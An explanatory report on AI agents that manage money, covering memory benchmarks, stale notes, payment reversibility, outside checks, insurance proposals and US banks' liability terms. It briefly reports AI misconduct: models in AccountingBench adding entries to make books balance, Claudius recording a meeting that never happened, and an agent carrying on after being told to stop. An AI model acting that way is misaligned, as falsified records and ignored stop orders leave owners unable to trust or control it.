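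### A simulated startup

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could run a company for a simulated year when they had to keep their own notes. Each agent started with $200,000 and eight employees. It chose contracts from a market, assigned staff to them and paid monthly wages, which rose with every completed contract. The penalty for missing a deadline was 35% of the advertised reward.

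About a third of the clients were traps. Once the agent accepted a contract from one of them, the simulation at least tripled the work, which made the deadline nearly impossible to meet. These clients offered good money and nothing identified them in advance, so the agent had to learn from its failures which ones to avoid. The harness kept only the latest 20 turns of history. Only a scratchpad survived this truncation, and the harness inserted it into the system prompt at every turn.

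Twelve models made three runs each. Five ended with more than $200,000 on average.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in three runs | Notes per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 | 10.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | over $200,000 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | under $200,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
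| GPT-5.4 Mini | under $200,000 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | under $200,000 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $200,000 | 2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | under $200,000 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 |

He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. Notes plausibly help by recording which clients to avoid. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its scratchpad about 34 times per run and had listed the trap clients by around turn 25. The three leading models accepted trap contracts at about a quarter of the next best model's rate. In two thirds of all runs, the model never noted a client to avoid, and half the models accepted trap contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random.

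### Did the notes cause the success?

Stronger models may earn more and also happen to take better notes, and the table gives some support to this reading. The rank correlation between the models' funds and their note-taking is about 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order, but it drops to about 0.33 without the top three models. Two of those three, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also the models that most often inspected contracts before accepting them, so their notes may be one sign of a generally careful approach.

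Writing notes does not ensure that an agent will follow them. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a contract was feasible and a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting them. Lost memory doesn't explain this, because the harness showed the model its scratchpad every turn.

Sonnet also stopped updating its notes, which still listed its funds as $152,000 when the real balance was −$3,000. The bill-paying agent made the same error, but in Sonnet's case it probably didn't cause the bankruptcy, because every turn began with a status report that included the current funds, and He and colleagues trace most of Sonnet's failed contracts to poor staffing. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run, accepted 12 trap contracts and failed all of them, but still made a profit.

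YC-Bench does not compare the same model with and without the scratchpad, so it doesn't show how much the notes helped. It does vary the length of the history from 20 to 50 turns for four models. Three did best with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 with 20, and all four did worse when the history was longer than that. This suggests that a much longer history would not help.

Removing the scratchpad might also do less damage than expected, because an agent with no notes could still have looked up the traps with a command that returned its record of successes and failures with each client. A note had the advantage of showing the warning every turn, even when the agent had no reason to look.

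*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes a closer test, which removed parts of one model's memory. GLM-5.3-Flash worked on tasks with tools that did not report all the side effects of an action. It completed 75% of tasks safely with its full memory, 65% without the component that tracked the current state of the records, and 40% without the stored rules about hidden side effects. The model was the same throughout, so the memory must account for the larger drop. The smaller drop is less certain, because the scores are all multiples of five and the test may have had as few as 20 tasks. The harness had also verified the rules before storing them, which an agent writing its own notes usually doesn't do.

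### When a false note becomes policy

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run a simulated online store for a year, three times in each of two harnesses. Final assets averaged 53% higher in the Hermes harness, which has its own memory. But Hermes also adds planning, code execution and reusable written procedures, and the simpler harness already had a document for notes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory. The best combination of model and harness reached 27.3% of the average for three people who had never run an online store.

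In two of the individual runs, memory preserved a mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 kept dated notes in Hermes and labelled its theories as validated or rejected. In one run it wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, although each product had its own demand. Its store shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end of the simulation as day 285. On day 282, with 83 days left, it stopped filling empty places in the store, and it corrected the error only after day 285 had passed.

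Qwen's error was discovered because it conflicted with the date. The theory about customers was harder to disprove, since an agent that keeps removing products never learns how well they would have sold. Labeling a note "validated" doesn't make it more reliable if the only evidence is the agent's own reasoning.

### Notes that agents keep rewriting

Many memory systems have a model turn its experience into general lessons and revise them as it gains more experience. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with and without such memories. The lessons often helped at first but later did harm.

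In one experiment, GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles with no memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, revising the lessons after each solution. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Both methods used the same information, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

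Newer models showed a similar pattern when they had full control over what to keep, revise and delete.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory, although Zhang and colleagues write that every model fell back to that baseline or below it. Some of the decline from the peak is also likely luck, because the peak is the best of several scores.

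A lesson can become wrong by losing the conditions under which it was true. For example, "the supplier accepts late payment in December" might become "the supplier accepts late payment". In a simulated online shop, lessons drawn from eight examples gave a success rate of 64%, while lessons drawn from 128 examples gave 20%, the same as no memory. Performance with raw records of past attempts stayed robust as the number of records grew.

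*Context as an Environment* (2026) reports a similar result for long conversations. A version of its system that kept summaries and discarded the originals scored 19.9 overall and close to zero on questions that needed exact values. An accounts agent should therefore keep the invoice as well as its own conclusions about it. But raw records grow without limit, so the agent will eventually need a way to condense or search them.

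### Decline over fifty sessions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) measured how ten memory systems decline as they accumulate 50 sessions of conversation, about 122,000 tokens. The researchers planted facts in the conversations, changed some of them later and added similar facts about other people and projects. At session 30, they also replaced the model that maintained the memory, and they compared the result with a run without the replacement. The table shows seven of the systems, running on GPT-6 Luna.

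| Memory system | Facts no longer stored | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value | Extra facts lost when the model changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 points | 35% | 1 point |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
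| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Repeatedly consolidated notes | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |

Systems that keep everything rarely lose a fact, but they often return outdated values. Consolidated notes reflect the latest changes but lose almost everything that stayed the same. In a payments department, a system that keeps everything, such as MemoryOS, might supply the number of an account that a supplier has closed, while consolidated notes might contain no account number.

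A model can also confuse similar facts when none of them has changed. As the number of similar entries in the raw history grew, GPT-4o mini increasingly gave someone else's value and rarely answered that it didn't know. An agent with a long list of suppliers could pay the wrong one as a result. The model was instructed to give only a value, which discouraged abstaining, so an agent that can ask questions might do better.

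Replacing the model, a routine part of maintenance, had almost no effect on systems that search stored text. It did affect systems in which a model rewrites the notes, because the new model rewrites everything the old one kept in its own way. The largest loss, 64 points, came when Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 and inherited its consolidated notes. A firm that upgrades its agent should compare the notes from before the change with those from several sessions after it.

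A better model improves only the steps that the model itself performs. Searching the raw history gave outdated values for 57% of changed facts with GPT-4o mini and 54% with GPT-6 Luna. With self-managed notes, the same upgrade cut the figure from 50% to 6%, because the model also decides what to write and what to replace.

Models had difficulty calculating values that depend on a whole series of changes, such as how many times a fact has changed, even with the full history in the context window. Calculating a balance from a list of past payments is a similar task.

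These figures are probably optimistic for working agents, because most of the questions named the fact to be recalled. When Zhu and colleagues instead requested a task that depended on the fact, such as writing an email to "my gym", accuracy fell. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the model asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of them.

### Noticing that a memory is out of date

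Finding the new value doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. With the correct statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the answer reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated value.

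The test may exaggerate the problem. The outdated statements were often true in the real world and the corrections were invented, so the models may have relied on what they had learned in training. They would not have learned a supplier's old account number that way. Still, deleting the old statement removes a risk that remains if a correction is only added beside it.

Many facts go out of date without anyone saying so. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 such cases from everyday life. In one, a user cycles to work but later mentions a broken leg. The table shows how Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model tested, handled three kinds of question. The second column applies them to the bill-paying agent.

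| Kind of question | Equivalent for the bill-paying agent | New information about the same thing | New information about something related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | "Do we still have $5,000?" | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | "Since we have $5,000, can you order the laptops?" | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the fact without mentioning it | "Can you order the laptops?" | 71% | 55% |

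Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2% over the six scores, and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. Newer models may do better. The low scores in the middle row are a concern for any firm whose staff instruct agents, because an employee who is mistaken about the balance will include the mistake in the request, and the agent may go along with it even if it can state the right balance when asked.

Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the strongest of the five existing memory systems in the test, to find where it failed. For questions that assumed the old fact was still true, its search returned the new information 77.5% of the time, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The problem began when the new information arrived. LightMem recalled the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update, so both versions stayed in memory with nothing to show which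 was valid.

When the prototype CUPMem writes a memory, it looks for older entries that the new information could affect, even indirectly, and marks them as current, outdated or unresolved. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The prototype still scored only 32% and 43% on questions that depended on a fact without mentioning it. The same team designed the test and the prototype, so other researchers should check how well the method works elsewhere.

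For payments, software can often identify outdated notes without a model's judgement. When a transfer goes through, the harness can immediately mark every saved balance for that account as outdated.

### What to keep in notes

Persistent memory is most valuable for facts that change slowly and aren't recorded anywhere else, such as a client's habit of adding work after signing a contract. Without a note, an agent may lose money again before it relearns the fact. A note that copies a changing figure from another source is more likely to be wrong when the agent reads it later. For a bank balance, the agent should save the name of the account and the tool that reads it, not the amount.

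The ledger isn't always enough either. If the agent orders $4,000 of laptops on Wednesday and the seller charges the firm on Friday, Thursday's bank balance will still include that $4,000, and only the agent's own records will show that it is already promised. Before making a new commitment, the agent needs the current balance from the bank and a list of unpaid orders from its notes. It should remove each order from the list once the ledger shows the payment.

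Notes also preserve errors when an agent records a guess as a fact. Claudius, for example, recorded a meeting that never happened. If the agent stores the source and date with each note, it can tell a bank record from its own inference and check the inference again.

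## Checks on payments and who bears the loss

Good notes and current records make wrong payments less likely, but an agent will still make some. Its owner has to decide which payments it may make alone, partly based on how much of the money they could recover.

### Getting the money back

In the United States, the position is roughly as follows.

| Payment method | Who can reverse a payment | Time limit |
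|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer, if the customer disputes the charge on accepted grounds | 60 days from the statement under federal law; card networks often allow about 120 |
| Bank debit, where the payee pulls the money | The payer's bank, if the payer did not authorise the debit | 60 days for a consumer's account, usually two banking days for a firm's |
| Wire | The sender, until its bank carries out the order; afterwards the receiving bank has to agree | Often minutes |
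| Instant payment | The recipient's side, if it agrees to a request to return the money | No right to reverse |
| Blockchain transfer | The recipient, by sending the tokens back | No right to reverse |

The Truth in Lending Act sets the federal limit for credit cards. Nacha, which writes the rules for ordinary transfers between US bank accounts, sets the limits for debits. Wires come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law the states have adopted. FedNow and RTP, the two US instant payment networks, treat a payment as final once it arrives.

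An agent's mistake is not always grounds for a card dispute. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit FinRegLab, lists the main grounds as unauthorised charges, goods that the customer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and errors such as miscalculations. If an agent orders the wrong laptops and the seller ships exactly what it ordered, none of these clearly applies.

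Article 4A addresses some of the mistakes an agent is likely to make. After a wire has gone through, the receiving bank may agree to cancel it if the sender paid twice, paid the wrong party or paid too much. But the bank can refuse, and the sender may then have to sue the recipient. The bank can generally rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. So if an agent gives the right supplier's name but invents the account number, the money can go to a stranger.

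When a firm sends money to a supplier through the ordinary bank network, Nacha's rules give it five banking days to reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a payment to the wrong account. The reversal can still fail if the recipient has emptied the account. Blockchain transfers offer even less recourse, although some issuers of stablecoins can freeze tokens they have issued. Stablecoins are tokens meant to hold a fixed value, such as one dollar. Nobody could freeze the tokens that Lobstar Wilde sent, and the recipient sold them within minutes.

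### When an agent should pay alone

Suppose a correct payment gains the owner G, such as the value of the work saved, and a wrong one loses L. If the agent is right with probability p, letting it pay is worthwhile on average when

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(L + G)

The same reasoning tells a model when to guess on a test that penalizes wrong answers. For a $10,000 payment that saves $20 of work, the confidence threshold is 10,000/10,020, or 99.8%. If the owner can expect to recover 95% of the money, the loss falls to $500 and the threshold to 500/520, or 96.2%. If staff also spend $200 worth of time on the dispute, the loss rises to $700 and the threshold to 700/720, or 97.2%.

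The formula can also set a maximum payment. An agent that is right 99% of the time breaks even when the loss is 99 times the gain, or $1,980 for the same $20 of work. With 95% recovery, the maximum payment rises to $39,600. A firm with only $12,000 in the bank should set a lower maximum, because losing $10,000 might close it.

The calculation also assumes that the person who would otherwise make the payment never makes mistakes. If that person gets 0.2% of payments wrong, the agent's threshold for the $10,000 payment falls from 99.8% to 99.6%.

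Estimating p is the hard part. The tests of abstention showed that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide, so the owner has to measure accuracy on past payments that someone has checked. An agent would need to make about 1,500 payments in a row without a mistake before its owner could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.2%. Many small firms would need years to collect that record, and they would have to start again if they changed the model. So for large irreversible payments, they will usually need checks that work even when the agent is wrong.

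### Checks outside the model

The harness or the bank can inspect a payment request after the model writes it and before any money moves. These checks don't depend on what the model remembers.

| Check | An error it stops | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer limit | The agent sends its whole balance instead of one payment | Ten wrong payments, each just under the limit |
| Approved recipients | The agent invents an account number | The agent pays the wrong approved supplier |
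| Amount from the system of record | The agent reads $1,300 as $7,300 on a scanned invoice | The record itself contains the wrong amount |
| Unique key for each payment | The bank's reply times out and the agent sends the payment again | A supplier reissues an invoice under a new number and the agent pays both |
| Delay before execution | The supplier reports a mistake the same afternoon | The invoice is wrong, but nobody looks at it during the delay |
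| Human approval | The agent asks to pay a company that nobody at the firm recognises | A convincing invoice asks for payment for goods that never arrived |

A limit on each transfer works better with a second limit on the day's total. For tokens, limits should apply to value rather than number, because the value of a fixed number of tokens can change a lot when the price is moving quickly.

A list of approved recipients protects the firm only if the agent can't add to it. Otherwise, an agent that invented an account number could add it to the list and then send money to it, much as the models in AccountingBench added entries to make their books balance. A change to a supplier's bank details also needs a separate check, such as a call to a phone number already on file.

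The unique key should come from facts that stay the same when the model rewrites its request, such as the supplier and the invoice number. But a key based only on the invoice number would block an agreed second instalment, so the system needs a way to record instalments.

Delaying a payment makes it reversible until the delay ends, provided the firm holds it in its own queue and someone can cancel it. Some DAOs use waiting periods in the same way. The harness should check the balance again when the delay ends, since another payment may have used the money.

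According to Quick and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in 2025, asks the user to approve purchases and refuses bank transfers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, but that training can fail. An outside check, such as an account connection that doesn't permit transfers, blocks them whatever the model writes.

### Approvers who stop reading

Human approval can catch errors that no fixed rule describes, but only if the approver examines the request. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments of $10,000, gets one wrong, and saves $20 of work on each of the other 99, for a total saving of $1,980. If wrong payments can't be recovered, the approver must catch about 80% of them to break even. If each review takes $5 worth of time, that rises to about 85%.

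The approver in this example sees 99 correct requests for every wrong one, which encourages approval without reading. Quick and colleagues describe a similar effect in which a constant stream of privacy policies, cookie notices and consent prompts leads many people to accept the default without understanding what they have authorized. Quick and colleagues also cite behavioral research in which people overestimated how much control they retained over digital services. People may read more carefully when a prompt concerns $10,000, so this evidence makes the risk plausible but doesn't show how often payment approvers miss errors.

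Careful reviewers can also miss fabrications while checking for other errors. The Australian department that checked the footnotes in Deloitte's report found broken links and wrong page numbers, but not the invented books. An approver who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice could make a similar mistake, because a tidy summary may still be false. The approval screen should show the original invoice beside the supplier's record and any earlier payments for the same order.

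A firm can send its approvers fewer requests by letting software approve small payments that match an order, a delivery and an approved account. It can also test how carefully approvers check requests by occasionally adding a wrong one that the harness will block even if they accept it. If they catch only half of these, their catch rate is well below the 80% in the example.

### Undoing a chain of actions

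Database engineers group related changes into a transaction, so that if one change fails, the database undoes the others. But an agent's work usually involves several organisations, and a firm's software can't undo changes to its bank's or supplier's records.

An older method for long transactions, called a saga, gives each step its own compensating action. Suppose an agent orders laptops, books a courier and pays a deposit, and the seller then cancels. The software works backwards, asking for the deposit back, cancelling the courier and closing the order. SagaLLM, a 2025 framework for groups of agents, applies this method to language models.

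A compensating action offsets an earlier step without erasing it. The refund is a new payment that the seller has to make, and the courier may charge a cancellation fee. A saga therefore works best when the other parties have agreed to refunds in advance. Its most useful lesson for payments may be that the agent should first complete every step it can still cancel, then have the checks run, and only then send the money.

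The software also has to correct the agent's records. Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" in managing agents' stored information. Their idea of recoverability covers records the agent derived from a mistake and decisions it based on those records. If a bank returns a duplicate payment but the agent's notes still show that the firm paid twice, the agent may deduct the supposed overpayment from the next invoice. Ding and colleagues also argue that a commitment to an outside party, such as a half-completed purchase, should remain traceable to the record that authorised it. Someone correcting the mistake could then find its source as well as the payment.

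### Paying for failures in advance

Training and checks won't catch every error, so another approach is to arrange compensation before the agent acts. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs. The researchers say that safety methods make failure less likely, but users who hand over money want an enforceable promise about what happens if the agent fails. They call this problem a "guarantee gap".

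The standard has three parts:

- **Escrow.** A separate account holds the fee for the agent's work and releases it only after someone or something has verified the result.
- **Collateral.** The company providing the agent sets aside its own money before the agent gets access to the user's.
- **Underwriting.** A third party can charge a premium and promise to reimburse the user if the agent fails.

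Escrow is enough for a task such as writing a report, where the user risks little beyond the fee. In a currency trade, the agent has to control the user's money before anyone can verify the result, so the fee held in escrow would cover only a small part of a loss. The proposal relies on underwriting for such tasks. It borrows from arrangements such as performance bonds in construction and the margin that traders deposit with clearinghouses. The standard is a set of software states that determines when to lock funds, how a user files a claim and what triggers a reimbursement.

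A guarantee moves a loss to someone else without making the payment more accurate. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time and nothing is recoverable, insuring a $10,000 payment costs at least $100 on average, five times the $20 of work the agent saves. At an error rate of 0.1%, the insurance costs $10, which is less than the work saved. The agent has to be about 99.8% accurate to break even, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. Insurance is still useful to a firm that couldn't survive a $10,000 loss, and having to post collateral gives the agent's provider a reason to prevent mistakes.

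The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk is the main obstacle. Insurers have long records of car accidents but little data on a model released last month. Failures may also happen at the same time, because thousands of customers can use the same model and an update could introduce the same error for all of them. An insurer that priced failures as independent might then be unable to pay every claim.

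The parties also need to agree on what counts as a failure. Suppose an owner tells an agent to get the best exchange rate by the end of the day, and the rate improves an hour after the agent trades. The result is disappointing, but the agent may have done nothing wrong. A transfer to an account that isn't on the approved list is much easier to judge, so guarantees may work first for payments that already have strict outside checks.

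### What the banks have told customers

Without a guarantee, the loss falls first on whoever is liable under the law and the contract. In autumn 2026, large US banks moved to make the customer liable and restricted what agents from outside companies can do. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let such agents log in or make transactions, though customers can share read-only data through certain providers. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) similarly describes the banks' common position as letting agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

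In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reports that agents usually access accounts with the customer's permission and login details, and that many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity follows the customer's wishes. Her sources say some agents seem to have acted independently of instructions. Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside agents, said it had not seen any "rogue" ones on its platforms. The reports come from unnamed sources and don't include the number of cases or the size of any losses.

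Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, says that it may treat requests from an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is firmer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes it as saying that such instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The customer remains responsible even if the agent acts on false or manipulated information. The agreement defines an agent so broadly that the term might include a scheduled bookkeeping script.

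Other banks took similar steps, according to *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the changes (Colliander, 2026). Under JPMorgan Chase's terms of October 27, customers who give an outside AI access accept all the risks and losses, including those from actions they did not intend. Citi's customers bear the loss even if the tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it. PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and Citizens sent its customers a similar message.

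The banks have good reason to worry about agents sending money to the wrong place, but they also have a commercial interest in keeping outside agents away. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Several banks are building their own agents, and Citi's new terms do not apply to those.

### Does access count as authorisation?

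The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main set of rules, Regulation E, limit how much consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. Someone who reports a stolen bank card within two business days generally loses no more than $50. But the limits don't cover transfers by a person the customer has given access, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission.

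Under Regulation E's official commentary, a customer is fully liable if a family member or co-worker with access to the account goes beyond the customer's instructions. By analogy, a customer who gives an agent a bank login and tells it to pay only the electricity bill would bear the loss if the agent paid an invented account. The result is much the same if the agent is treated as a tool, because the customer would then have made the payment using faulty software. The bank has also made no error of its own if it carried out exactly the instruction it received.

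The customer can argue that giving software access to an account is different from giving it to a family member. Colliander cites the marketing scholar Kacy Kim, who points out that consumers approve goals rather than every click. An agent can turn a sensible goal into a payment that no reasonable person would have approved, and the customer may have no way to foresee it. Neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer has given access. The customer's argument is probably stronger when a thief steals login details from the agent, because the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained access through fraud or robbery. The act also bars contracts from waiving the rights it gives consumers, so Citi's term on hacked tools may not be enforceable in every case.

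Customers aren't responsible for transfers an agent makes after they tell the bank they have withdrawn the agent's permission, so the banks' terms on withdrawing permission matter. Wells Fargo requires customers to revoke an agent's access in time, keep proof and produce it on request. The bank explains that customers can grant and withdraw access outside its systems, where it can't see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer whom Colliander quotes from *American Banker*, asks what happens if the customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop but carried on.

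Summer Yue's agent continued after she told it to stop, and Ding and colleagues note that a stored credential can keep working long after the user meant it to expire. A customer who wants to end an agent's access should therefore tell the agent, change the login details and notify the bank.

Regulators have begun to examine the new terms. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on December 7 that they were reviewing how banks assign liability for agents. The next day, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that California was asking whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers.

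Even a ruling in consumers' favor would not cover many of the agents that handle money. Regulation E does not protect business accounts. Under Article 4A, a firm is generally bound by a wire order that passed a reasonable security procedure agreed with its bank, even if nobody authorised the order. An agent with the firm's login details can pass that procedure. Consumer protection for stablecoin payments is also uncertain. Quick and colleagues report that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not define which "funds" it covers, and that the 2025 stablecoin law did not settle the question.

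Merchants can also bear the loss. When a customer disputes a card payment made without a physical card, the card networks usually put the loss on the merchant's bank, which passes it to the merchant. Agents never present a physical card, so merchants have a reason to block them. Some people in the industry want to exempt merchants from these losses and have the providers of shopping agents warn customers that they would have weaker rights to dispute a payment. Many in the payments business would treat an agent's mistake like a human representative's, leaving the customer and the agent's provider to settle the loss between them.

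Quick and colleagues note that some software licences disclaim liability for the product once the customer has installed it, so the customer may have little recourse. It is also unclear how responsibility is divided between the developer of a model and a company that builds a financial agent on top of it. A firm choosing an agent should settle in the contract who pays for a misdirected transfer, up to what amount, and what evidence the firm would need to make a claim.
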